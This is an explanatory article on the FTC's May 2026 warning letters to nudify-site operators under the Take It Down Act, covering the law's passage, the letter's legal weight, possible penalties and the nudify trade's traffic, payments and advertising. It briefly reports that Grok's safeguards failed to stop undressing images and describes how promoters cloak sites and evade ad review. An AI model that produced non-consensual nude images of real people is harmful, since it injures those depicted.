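# The FTC's May 2026 warning letters to makers of AI "nudify" tools

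## What the FTC did in May 2026, and the law it was enforcing

On 20 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The agency said the companies appeared to be breaking the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images shared without consent, because they gave people no way to ask for such images to be removed from their sites. The requirement to offer a way to make these requests had become enforceable the day before.

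The FTC (2026) announced the letters in a press release but did not name the recipients. The text it posted online is a template with bracketed blanks for the company and platform names. The legal news service JURIST's article, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), included no statement from any of the companies. These documents therefore don't show which sites the letters concerned or whether any of them has changed since.

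The timing of the letters followed the law's schedule. President Donald Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Publishing such images became a crime at once, while platforms had a year to set up a procedure for removing them, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). On 11 May 2026, the FTC reminded 15 large technology companies of the approaching deadline, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. On 19 May the FTC (2026) began to enforce the removal duty and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. It sent the nudify letters the next day.

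The FTC's two mailings in May 2026 had little in common, though some press reports conflated them. The letters of 11 May went to well-known companies. The FTC listed the technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent); the social and messaging services Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit, Discord and Pinterest; the dating companies Match Group and Bumble; and Automattic and SmugMug, which host blogs and photographs. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, signed these letters. In the text, the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, he explained what the law would soon require and made no accusations. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, sent the letters of 20 May. In the template that the FTC (2026) published, he wrote that the agency had reason to believe the recipient was already violating the law.

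The Record's *FTC warns 12 major tech firms of violating Take It Down Act* nevertheless described the 12 recipients as major tech firms, which would put companies like Apple and Meta among the accused. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reported that the FTC had told the sites to stop offering nudify tools, but the template contains no such instruction. Mufarrige advised the companies to comply with the Act and stop any conduct that could violate the law, and it is far from obvious that merely offering the tool could do so.

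### A consumer agency and its powers

The FTC polices business conduct. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the agency can investigate companies, publish guidance for them and bring cases. A case may end in a court order to stop or, for some violations, in civil penalties, which are sums that the company pays to the government. The FTC does not prosecute crimes. That work falls to the Justice Department, which in June 2026 seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). (A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a person, usually made with AI.)

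The FTC had already brought a case over intimate images in 2018, alleging that Emp Media violated the FTC Act by disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without their consent. The Take It Down Act gave the agency a more specific requirement to enforce, that platforms have a removal procedure in place by a fixed date. The law treats a platform that fails to comply as though it had broken an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. Congress also let the agency enforce the requirement against nonprofit organisations, which the FTC Act does not usually cover, according to the Congressional Research Service.

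### Why "revenge porn" is a poor name

Lawyers and regulators use the term nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, for nude or sexual images of a real person, authentic or faked, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Newspapers and politicians often say "revenge porn". The 19th (2024), a news outlet, could not determine where the phrase began, but pointed to websites of the early 2000s that encouraged men to post intimate photographs of former girlfriends as "revenge" for a break-up. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US group that supports victims and campaigns for legislation, objects in *Guiding the Narrative* that perpetrators coined the term.

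The word "revenge" suggests that the victim provoked the act, and it leaves out people who act for money, status or amusement. In a 2017 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative survey of adult social media users in the United States, nearly 80% of perpetrators said they had not intended to cause harm. That figure is probably too high, because people who admit to such conduct may well play down their malice. But the group also lists cases that plainly did not involve revenge, such as that of a California Highway Patrol officer who shared pictures from an arrested woman's phone as part of a "game" among officers.

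Some critics, including people in the adult industry, also object to the word "porn." Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade group, told The 19th that the label makes performers or platforms look complicit in the abuse. The phrase "revenge porn" fits faked images even less well, since the person shown may never have posed for an intimate picture or had any relationship with the person who made it.

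The choice of words has had legal consequences. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative complains that many state laws treat the offence as harassment and punish it only if the perpetrator wanted to hurt the victim, so people who do it for profit escape. That gap matters for nudify tools because their operators may have no grudge against the people in the pictures. The term NCII is also disputed. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Identifying Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) lists it among the terms to reject, and many researchers prefer "image-based sexual abuse". Victims still search for help under "revenge porn", so C. A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents them, keeps that phrase on its website alongside another term.

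### A crime of publishing and a duty to remove

The final text of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two main parts. Section 2 makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, subject to further conditions that differ for adults and children. The image may be authentic or a "digital forgery", the Act's term for a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is under 18. Section 2 also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such images.

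Section 3 applies to "covered platforms", the websites, apps and online services that meet a definition later in the Act. A covered platform must give anyone shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for them, a way to request its removal, and must explain the procedure in plain language. Once the platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

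The FTC enforces only Section 3 of the Act, so the letters of May 2026 rest on that section. If a man posts a fake nude of a colleague on a social network, he may face federal prosecution under Section 2, but the network faces FTC action only if it has no removal procedure or fails to act on a request. Neither section makes it an offence merely to create an image or to supply the software that creates it, though some descriptions of the bill suggested otherwise. Caldwell (2025), for instance, wrote in *House OKs Anti-‘Revenge Porn’ Bill Backed by Melania Trump* that the bill would impose penalties for creating deepfake pornography.

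The removal duty was the bigger change. When the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative began in 2013, three states had criminal laws that applied directly to sharing intimate images without consent. By the summer of 2024, 49 states did, according to The 19th, and in 2022 Congress had given victims a federal right to sue whoever disclosed their images. These laws mainly targeted the person who shared the image. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and only a victim who took the picture herself can bring a copyright claim. As a result, an image could stay online even after the person who shared it was convicted.

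### From a Texas school to the statute book

The case that led to the bill began with such a tool. On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to messages from a friend telling her that fake nudes of her were circulating. A classmate had run a picture from her Instagram account through an AI program, according to CBS News' *Teen victim of AI-generated "deepfake pornography" urges Congress*. Within a day, altered photographs of nine girls were going around the school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

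Berry's mother, Anna McAdams (2024), told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Mrs. Anna McAdams* that the boy had spread the images through several Snapchat accounts. She said the school board argued that its student code had no provision for an offence involving AI, and the boy got probation on a misdemeanour charge. By her account, Snapchat answered neither a warrant from the sheriff's department nor her own requests until June 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz's office reached the company and the images came down after eight and a half months. Berry (2024), in *Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry*, added that removing the images from Snapchat did not remove the copies on other people's devices.

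Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims* gives the bill's aims as making publication a federal crime and having social media and similar sites remove the images. McAdams asked the committee for both, with punishment for people who do what the classmate did and a 48-hour removal deadline for companies like Snapchat. She mentioned the app once and did not ask for any action against its maker.

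The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), as introduced, closely matched that request. Its removal duty covered only services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, a description that fits Snapchat well but a nudify site poorly.

In September Cruz tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. He opened his speech with the story of a student who used AI to "nudify" a classmate. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected. Their exchange, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), was bitter. Cruz pointed out that the bill borrowed its criminal provisions from another bill Booker had helped negotiate, and raised the possibility of an election-year motive. Booker replied that he wanted laws without "unintended criminal consequences" and accused Cruz of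 half-truths, but did not identify a clause he wanted to change.

After two months of negotiation, Booker signed on as a co-sponsor. *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked* (Fox, 2024) reported that the new draft applied the removal duty to a wider range of websites and strengthened the requirement to tell users about their rights. Under the amended text in the Congressional Record (2024) for 3 December, a service could also be a covered platform if it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available NCII in the regular course of its business, whether or not it is mainly a forum for its users. Without that clause, the FTC would have had to argue in 2026 that an image generator is mainly a forum for its users.

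The Senate passed the amended bill the same day. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, did not block it but recorded two reservations in the Congressional Record (*Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites*, 2024). He feared that the removal duty might pressure encrypted messaging providers to weaken their encryption, and that people might use takedown requests to suppress lawful speech. The House did not pass the bill before that Congress ended, so its sponsors had to start again in January 2025. The Senate passed it again on 13 February.

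The White House backed the Take It Down Act before the House voted on it. First Lady Melania Trump joined victims at a roundtable in March 2025 to press the House for a vote, an event described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*, and President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the bill. The House passed it on 28 April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025) lists 207 Republicans and 202 Democrats in favour and two Republicans against. The two were Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who called the bill "ripe for abuse", and Eric Burlison of Missouri.

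The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* lists Meta, Snap, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X, Amazon, Bumble and Match Group among more than 120 organisations supporting the law. Nine of the 15 companies that received Ferguson's reminder a year later had therefore endorsed it, directly or through a subsidiary.

Those companies run services where other people post images. A nudify company makes the image, usually for a customer who may then post it elsewhere. Section 3 applies only after an image is on a platform and the person in it, or someone acting for that person, has asked for its removal. A company that responded to the FTC's letter by adding a request form and honouring every request might satisfy the agency's stated complaint and still go on making fake nudes, so it is unclear whether a law requiring platforms to remove images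 can restrain a business that makes them.

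## What the warning letter says and what legal force it has

In a two-page letter, Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, told each of the 12 companies that it appeared to lack a removal procedure. He did not call nudify tools illegal or order any company to shut one down. The letter imposes no penalty, but it could make a later one easier to win, because a company that received it will struggle to convince a court that it did not know about the law.

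### The text in order

The FTC's published template (2026) begins with the agency's mission to protect Americans "without unduly burdening legitimate business activity". Mufarrige then cites the agency's authority under Section 5 of the FTC Act and Section 3 of the Take It Down Act.

He then summarised the removal duty and the definition of a covered platform, but did not tell the recipient whether it counted as a forum for users' content or as a regular publisher of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Lawyers can dispute whether either description fits a nudify tool, and the template contains no argument about this.

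The letter's summary is a little stricter than the statute. Mufarrige wrote that a platform must remove known identical copies within 48 hours, whereas the statute requires reasonable efforts to find and remove them. He also left out the requirement to post a plain-language notice explaining the procedure. Neither simplification matters much to a site that has no procedure, and he enclosed a copy of the Act with the letter.

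The accusation takes up two sentences. Mufarrige wrote that, based on information staff had reviewed, there was "reason to believe" that the platform was covered by the Act and had not complied. He did not describe the information, but staff had probably looked at the sites themselves, since the FTC (2026) had opened its complaint website only the day before. He then mentioned potential violations "including" the lack of a removal procedure, which implies there could be others, but he specified none.

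The template does not identify a specific image, victim or ignored request. It did not need to, because the Act gave every covered platform until 19 May to set up its procedure, and a company that missed the deadline could break this part of the law before anyone had asked it to remove anything.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, "reason to believe" is only the standard the Commission must meet to issue a complaint, before the accused company has presented its side at a hearing. The FTC (2018) explained in a note to an earlier press release that it files a complaint when it has reason to believe someone is breaking the law and a case appears to be in the public interest, and that the court then decides the case. The commissioners had voted 2–0 to authorise that complaint. The nudify letters came at an even earlier stage. They stated the staff's belief, and the template mentions no vote. Mufarrige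 acknowledged that the letter did "not reflect a formal determination" that the recipient had violated the Act.

He nonetheless advised the company to comply immediately. He wrote that staff were monitoring the market and would take further action "as warranted", and he warned of court injunctions and civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

In the closing paragraph, Mufarrige gave the company 48 hours to contact him about its plan for complying. This deadline is separate from the Act's 48-hour limit for taking an image down, which runs from a valid removal request. Mufarrige's 48 hours started with his email of Wednesday 20 May, ended that Friday and required only a reply. The Act sets no penalty for missing his deadline, although a company that ignored it would find it harder to present itself later as cooperative. The agency normally allows several days for a reply, according to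 the FTC's general explanation of warning letters.

### Why some readers saw a ban

The template does not include the word "nudify" and mentions artificial intelligence only in a footnote. Mufarrige could have sent the same text to a dating site or a discussion forum by changing only the recipient's name. The public knows that the recipients offered nudify tools because the FTC said so in its press release.

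The ABA Journal reported that the FTC had warned the sites to stop offering the tools, most likely because of a line near the end of the letter. In it, Mufarrige told recipients to review their practices and "cease and desist any conduct that could violate these legal requirements". The journal seems to have taken "conduct" to mean nudifying, but the only conduct Mufarrige had identified as a likely violation was the failure to offer a removal procedure. A nervous operator might still read the line as a hint about the tool, which may have been part of its purpose.

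The phrase "cease and desist" also has a formal meaning in FTC law that does not apply here. Under Section 5, the Commission can issue a cease-and-desist order only after it has served a complaint, given the company at least 30 days' notice of a hearing and put its findings of fact in writing. The company then has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the order. Once the order is final, violating it carries a civil penalty. None of these steps preceded Mufarrige's letter, so a company that ignores it is not violating a cease-and-desist order.

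The Record mixed up the two mailings of May 2026, so its article also says the accused companies received advice meant for the large platforms. That advice covered hashes (short codes computed from images that let a platform recognise copies), sharing them with the nonprofit StopNCII.org, and giving each removal request a tracking number. These suggestions for running a removal system well do not appear in the nudify template, which accuses the recipient and gives it two days to respond.

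### What a warning letter is worth

The FTC often sends warning letters, on many subjects. Its *Warning Letters* page listed 792 entries in July 2026, including a template about its contact lens and eyeglass rules. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* describes a similar set of letters. In those, the agency made no finding that the recipients had used fake or manipulated reviews, but warned them of a possible lawsuit and the same $53,088 penalty ceiling. Unlike the nudify template, in which only the names and contact details vary, those letters had a space for allegations specific to each company, drawn from consumer complaints and information the companies had supplied.

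The FTC says that warning letters are not formal enforcement actions and that legal action may or may not follow. It also says that recipients "overwhelmingly" correct the problem quickly, but it gives no figures and is referring mainly to misleading advertising. Recipients in those cases are often established businesses with reputations to protect, whereas an anonymous operator selling fake nudes has less reason to care what the agency thinks.

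Outsiders will have trouble finding out how the 12 companies responded. Recipients' replies are usually not public, and the FTC's policy is not to comment on whether a company has received a letter, answered it in time or promised to change.

### From a letter to a civil penalty

A company does not ordinarily owe a civil penalty for its first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on unfair practices. The Act reserves those penalties for companies that violate a specific FTC rule, disobey an order or knowingly do something the agency has condemned in an earlier decision. Congress avoided this limit in Section 3(b)(1) of the Take It Down Act, which treats a failure to "reasonably comply" with the removal duty as a violation of an FTC rule, even though the FTC never wrote one. The word "reasonably" may protect a platform that takes 50 hours over a difficult request, but it is unlikely to protect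 a platform that has no removal procedure.

Section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act, the penalty provision that Mufarrige cited, also requires proof that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A court may infer that knowledge where the circumstances fairly support it. Ignorance of the law can therefore be a defence, which is unusual.

In the letter, Mufarrige named the platform, identified the missing procedure, stated the penalty and enclosed the statute. A company that read it and did nothing could hardly plead ignorance for the period that followed. The FTC may still have to show that the email reached someone in charge, which could be difficult if the operator uses false contact details.

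The agency has used old letters in this way before. In 2010 it told 78 retailers to stop labelling rayon textiles as bamboo, and it later relied on that letter when it sought civil penalties, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Uses Civil Penalty Authority in Rayon-as-Bamboo Cases*. Those cases rested on the neighbouring Section 5(m)(1)(B), which applies to practices that the FTC has condemned in an earlier decision. It requires actual knowledge, a harder standard to meet than the one for rule violations, where a court may infer knowledge from the circumstances. Since the agency relied on a warning letter under the harder standard, it will presumably rely on one against a nudify site too.

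The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The statute still lists a maximum of $10,000 per violation, but inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. That maximum still applied in mid-July 2026. Under Section 5(m)(1)(C), each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule is a separate violation.

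Suppose a site had no removal procedure for 30 days, from 20 May to 18 June. It could owe at most $53,088 if the whole period counted as one violation, or $1,592,640 (30 × $53,088) if each day counted as a separate violation. The daily count seems the more natural reading, since the failure continues each day the site has no procedure. But no court has settled how to count violations of the Take It Down Act.

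The FTC might also want to count every victim whose request a site ignored, but the Act's wording could make that difficult. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request through its own procedure. A company that never set up a procedure could argue that it never received a valid request. A judge might reject that argument, but the FTC would still be safer charging the company with failing to set up a procedure.

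The maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a company would actually pay. Section 5 requires the court to consider how culpable the company was, whether it had done anything similar before, what it can afford, how the penalty would affect its ability to stay in business and whatever else justice requires. On 3 January 2025, a federal appeals court held in a telemarketing case that a judge may not "reflexively award the statutory maximum", according to the opinion reproduced in the defendant's petition to the Supreme Court (Day Pacer, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2025). The ruling concerned the same penalty provision that Mufarrige cited.

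Some of these factors could count against a nudify company. One with large revenues could not claim to be unable to pay, and a judge might care little whether a business that makes fake nudes of people without their consent survives. Ignoring a warning letter would also make the company look more culpable. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) notes that daily counting can produce totals that almost nobody could pay. The article adds that the FTC often opens settlement talks near the maximum but does not routinely impose it, and that prompt remedial action can reduce the penalty. The daily count may therefore matter most as a starting point for negotiation.

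Before the FTC can sue for a penalty, the U.S. Code requires it to notify the Attorney General in writing and undertake to consult. The Justice Department can then bring the case on the FTC's behalf, and the FTC may sue in its own name only if the department has not acted within 45 days. If the FTC had given notice on 22 May, when Mufarrige's deadline expired, it would have had to wait until early July. The FTC can seek an injunction, a court order to stop or correct the violation, without waiting for the department. An injunction might be more useful than a penalty against a site that lacks a removal procedure.

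If the FTC settles a penalty case, Section 5 requires it to publish its reasons and get the court's approval, so the outcome would be public, unlike a reply to a warning letter, which can stay private.

### The case in the footnote

Mufarrige put a second legal theory in a footnote. He had reminded recipients that they must obey the FTC Act as well as the Take It Down Act, and as an example he cited *FTC v. Emp Media Inc.*, the agency's 2018 case over intimate images. He added that the nonconsensual distribution of intimate images can include sharing one made with artificial intelligence. For that he cited a page of FTC consumer advice, which has no legal force.

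EMP Media ran MyEx.com, a site that invited visitors to "Add Your Ex". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), filed jointly with the state of Nevada, counted about 12,620 entries in December 2017. The site posted intimate pictures with details such as the person's name, town and social media accounts, and let strangers rate and comment on the pictures. Victims who wanted to be taken off the site were told to pay between $499 and $2,800. EMP Media took in more than $4 million from January 2014 to April 2016.

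At least one of the pictures appears to have been a fake. A parent told the FTC that the site showed their daughter's face photoshopped onto a naked woman's body, and that someone wanted about $500 to remove it. The complaint quotes this as evidence of the removal fees and makes no separate legal point about faked images, so it only slightly supports Mufarrige's footnote.

The FTC brought two counts of unfair practices, one for soliciting and disclosing the images together with personal information, and one for charging people to have them removed. It asked the court to stop the conduct and make the defendants give up their gains. It did not ask for civil penalties, because in 2018 no rule or statute like the Take It Down Act authorized them for this kind of conduct.

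One of the operators, Neil Infante, settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*. He accepted a judgment of $205,000, but the FTC agreed to suspend it once he had paid $15,000, because he could not afford more. EMP Media and another operator, Shad Applegate, did not defend the case, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada took the allegations as true and ordered them to pay $2,022,930 in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment and Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2018). The court also barred them from running MyEx.com, posting intimate images without written consent and charging removal fees, and told hosting companies to disable any such site that they knew belonged to these defendants.

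The MyEx case is a weak precedent. The court did find violations of federal and state law, as the FTC announced, but nobody argued the other side and the judge wrote no analysis of why the conduct was unfair. The money would also be harder to obtain today. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had used to sue MyEx allows courts to issue injunctions but not to award money of that kind.

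The case is more encouraging about operators who try to disappear. In 2013, after the domain registrar GoDaddy forwarded reports of underage content, Applegate changed the site's contact details to a fictitious name and an address in Amsterdam. By July 2017, MyEx.com was using a registrar in Panama and belonged on paper to a company in the British Virgin Islands. It still went offline shortly after the FTC sued. But the FTC could name Applegate and Infante in its complaint because both had been officers of a Nevada company, and it may have nobody to name behind a nudify site.

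The FTC Act may apply even to a wholly foreign operator, because it covers unfair practices in foreign commerce that are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States. That provision will expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

### Could the FTC treat the tool itself as unfair?

The FTC's 2018 case was against MyEx.com, a site that published images. The FTC could largely repeat that case against any nudify site with a public gallery, since it also publishes images. A tool that only sends the finished picture to one customer would be a new kind of target.

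Under Section 5(n), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The person in a fake nude is not the tool's customer but may still count as a consumer. The FTC treated MyEx's victims as consumers even though many of them never bought anything from it.

The argument that victims could not reasonably have avoided the harm is stronger against a nudify tool than against MyEx. MyEx's removal policy advised people who did not want their pictures online to be more careful about whom they sent them to. The advice was callous, but some victims could have taken that precaution. A girl whose classmate runs an ordinary Instagram picture of her through a nudify tool could have protected herself only by keeping every photograph of herself off the internet. An operator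 might argue that the tool benefits customers who alter pictures of themselves or of consenting partners, but would need to show that it has a significant number of such customers.

Injury is the difficult part to prove. In the 2018 complaint, the FTC relied on publication and on the personal details that let strangers identify and harass the victims. Against a private tool, it would have to argue that making the image is itself an injury, or that the tool is likely to cause injury because customers share what they make. The words "likely to cause" allow for the second argument, and evidence of what customers do with the images could make it persuasive. The agency could also cite the many criminal laws against NCII as evidence of public policy, but Section 5(n) forbids it to make public policy the main basis of its case.

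The Take It Down Act expressly preserves the FTC's powers under other laws, so a company could hardly argue that the Act, by regulating the removal of intimate images, prevents the FTC from acting against the tool itself.

If the FTC won, it could obtain an order to stop making the images, which the Take It Down Act does not obviously offer. It would get no civil penalty for a first offence. But if it used its own administrative procedure and secured a final cease-and-desist order against one nudify company, it could send that order to the others and seek penalties from any that knowingly continued the practice, under Section 5(m)(1)(B), the provision from the bamboo cases. Each company could still contest the facts of its own case. A settlement with the first company would not let the FTC do this, because the provision excludes consent orders, and neither would a court default judgment like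 the one against MyEx.

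## What nudify tools are, who uses them and what they earn

Nudify tools come as websites, phone apps and chat bots, and some make sexual scenes as well as nudes. Customers need no technical skill and only one picture, which can come from a social media page or a school yearbook. Operators don't publish accounts and customers rarely identify themselves, so researchers study the business by counting sites, visits, advertisements and images. Their totals differ enormously, with revenue figures ranging from $36 million a year for nudify websites to $3.9 billion for a set of phone apps, though the larger figure almost certainly includes a lot of money that people spent on other things.

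### Nudify tools and related technology

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) divides the technology behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) into 11 categories. Nudify tools are interfaces, the websites and apps that let people without expertise use a generative model. Generative models, the trained programs that produce the images, are a separate category, and so are distribution channels, where people post the results. A business can fall into more than one category. A nudify site with a public gallery, for example, is also a distribution channel.

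Face-swap software puts one person's face on someone else's body in an existing picture or video. A nudify tool, strictly defined, keeps the original photograph and replaces the clothing with simulated nudity. A general image model can edit any picture, and its safeguards determine whether people can use it to undress someone in a photo. Those safeguards failed badly at Grok, the chatbot on X, in late 2025. A site that only hosts fakes doesn't create them.

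Researchers define nudify tools differently, which affects their counts. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, surveyed 181 websites. Its categories include face-swap sites and general image and video editors that lack safeguards. Patane was stricter in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research firm Graphika. He counted a service only if it advertised itself as a nudifier or if he was highly confident that it offered nudified images. He excluded AI companion services, which simulate a girlfriend or boyfriend, because the explicit pictures they produce need not show a real person.

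### How the software invents a body

Nudify tools generate a fake body to replace the clothed parts of a photograph. The photograph records light from the fabric and holds almost no information about the skin underneath, so the model fills the area based on what bodies tend to look like in the very large number of pictures it was trained on. It matches the result to the pose, skin tone and lighting of the rest of the image. Two attempts on the same photograph can give two different bodies. The face is still the person's own, so classmates or colleagues can recognise them.

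Nudify tools generate a body based on the images they were trained on. DeepNude, an early nudify app from 2019, made fake nudes from pictures of women but could not do the same with pictures of men, because its developer had trained it only on images of women (Ding and Suresh, 2025, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*).

Before DeepNude, users of the discussion site Reddit were already putting the faces of famous women into pornography. By December 2017 they were doing so in a forum that had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. The face-swap programs of the time took considerable skill to use, and the results varied in quality. DeepNude was easier to use and reached more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues. Larger image models followed in the 2020s and produced far more realistic pictures. At first, making such a model depict a particular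 woman meant training it further on about 20 clear photographs of her, which was easiest to do with celebrities because so many pictures of them are available. Current tools can depict anybody from a single photograph.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, dates the change to 2023, when girls in at least nine countries found that male classmates had used AI to make nudes of them. Elliston Berry, whose case led to the Take It Down Act, was one of the girls targeted that year. In mid-2025, shortly after Congress passed the Act, Indicator found that more and more of the sites could also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video or a picture of the person in a sexual pose.

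### What customers pay

Most of the websites give away a few images and then charge. Some sell monthly subscriptions. Others sell their own currency, which customers spend on each picture; Patane found names such as coins, tokens, "gems" and "desires". A 2025 study by Gibson and colleagues, cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), audited 20 paid sites and found prices as low as $0.06 an image. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue puts the low end at about $1. The two samples differ, and bulk discounts may account for some of the gap. At $1 an image, the $53,088 maximum penalty that the FTC mentioned in its letters equals the revenue from about 53,000 pictures.

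Many nudify sites show the logos of familiar payment companies to reassure customers, but often route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which hides it from the banks. Some sites, and most nudify bots on the messaging service Telegram, accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google may therefore be handling payments for nudes that they would not knowingly allow an app to sell.

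Operators also find customers through affiliate schemes, which let anyone post a link to a nudify site and collect a share of what visitors spend there. One prominent service says its affiliates have made $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this. As a result of these schemes, many people who promote a tool have no formal part in running it.

The best-known estimate of what nudify websites earn comes from *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), which puts the total at up to $36 million a year. Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos, the lead investigator, reviewed 85 sites by hand for Indicator and combined their observations with data from outside services. They believed nobody had estimated the trade's total revenue before. The figure is an upper bound, made without access to any company's accounts, and it excludes phone apps.

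Their audit's findings about suppliers are more reliable, because they came from the sites' source code. Amazon or Cloudflare, which also serve ordinary shops, appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2026 that a smaller number of linked operators often ran the sites, sharing hosting and branding. If so, the FTC's 12 letters may have reached fewer than 12 independent businesses, or a few letters may have reached operators with many sites.

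### Visitors and advertising

The 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them to the busiest site. That total probably double-counts people who visited several sites, and some visitors may have come for something harmless, since the survey covers some general editing tools. Indicator tracked a narrower group of ten leading nudify sites, which had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the most notorious had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions had been in force since May 2025 but had evidently not deterred visitors to these sites.

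More than half of the traffic to the ten busiest sites in the 2026 survey (52.4%) came from people who went straight to the address. Another 25% came from unpaid search results, 16.1% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertisements. Advertising may matter more than its share suggests, since someone who first sees a site in an advertisement can later type in the address.

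Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, forbids advertisements for nudify tools, but Indicator found more than 25,000 of them on its platforms in 2025, including at least 9,156 for 11 tools after 10 September. In 2026, Indicator had counted at least 11,000 by early September (*Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). Of the 2026 advertisements, at least 5,909 promoted web domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. The lower total for 2026 does not show that advertising declined, because both totals are minimums and the advertisers have become harder to spot.

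Patane describes how nudify tools are promoted. The advertisements now avoid the word "undress" and promise "spicy" or "naughty" videos beside a blurred picture of a woman. Some of the sites behind them use cloaking, which shows an innocent page to automated checkers and the real one to people. Promoters have also planted documents full of nudify keywords on the websites of universities and state agencies, since search engines tend to trust those addresses. On X, a network of about 45,000 probably automated accounts posted more than 74,000 messages for a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. In a sample of ten of the busiest accounts, hardly anyone responded.

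Some of the advertised services in Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* appeared to attract customers but deliver no nudes, so scammers have probably joined the trade. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) documents more than 300 advertisements containing such imagery on Facebook and Instagram. Most used a photograph of a child that someone had altered with AI. The vast majority of the advertisements promoted AI apps from China, many of which could nudify people.

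### The app stores and the $3.9 billion

Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps, but the Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates large technology companies, searched their app stores for them three times in 2026. In January it found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*. For the group's *Dangerous by Design*, in April, researchers searched the stores for words such as "nudify" and got working apps, advertisements for others and suggestions for further searches. They listed 18 apps from Apple's store and 20 from Google's, which together had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue (Android Authority, 2026).

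The October count in the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) was much higher. Researchers set up two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States, searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that came up for each. To avoid harming anyone, they used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, and asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body. They classed 135 apps as nudify apps.

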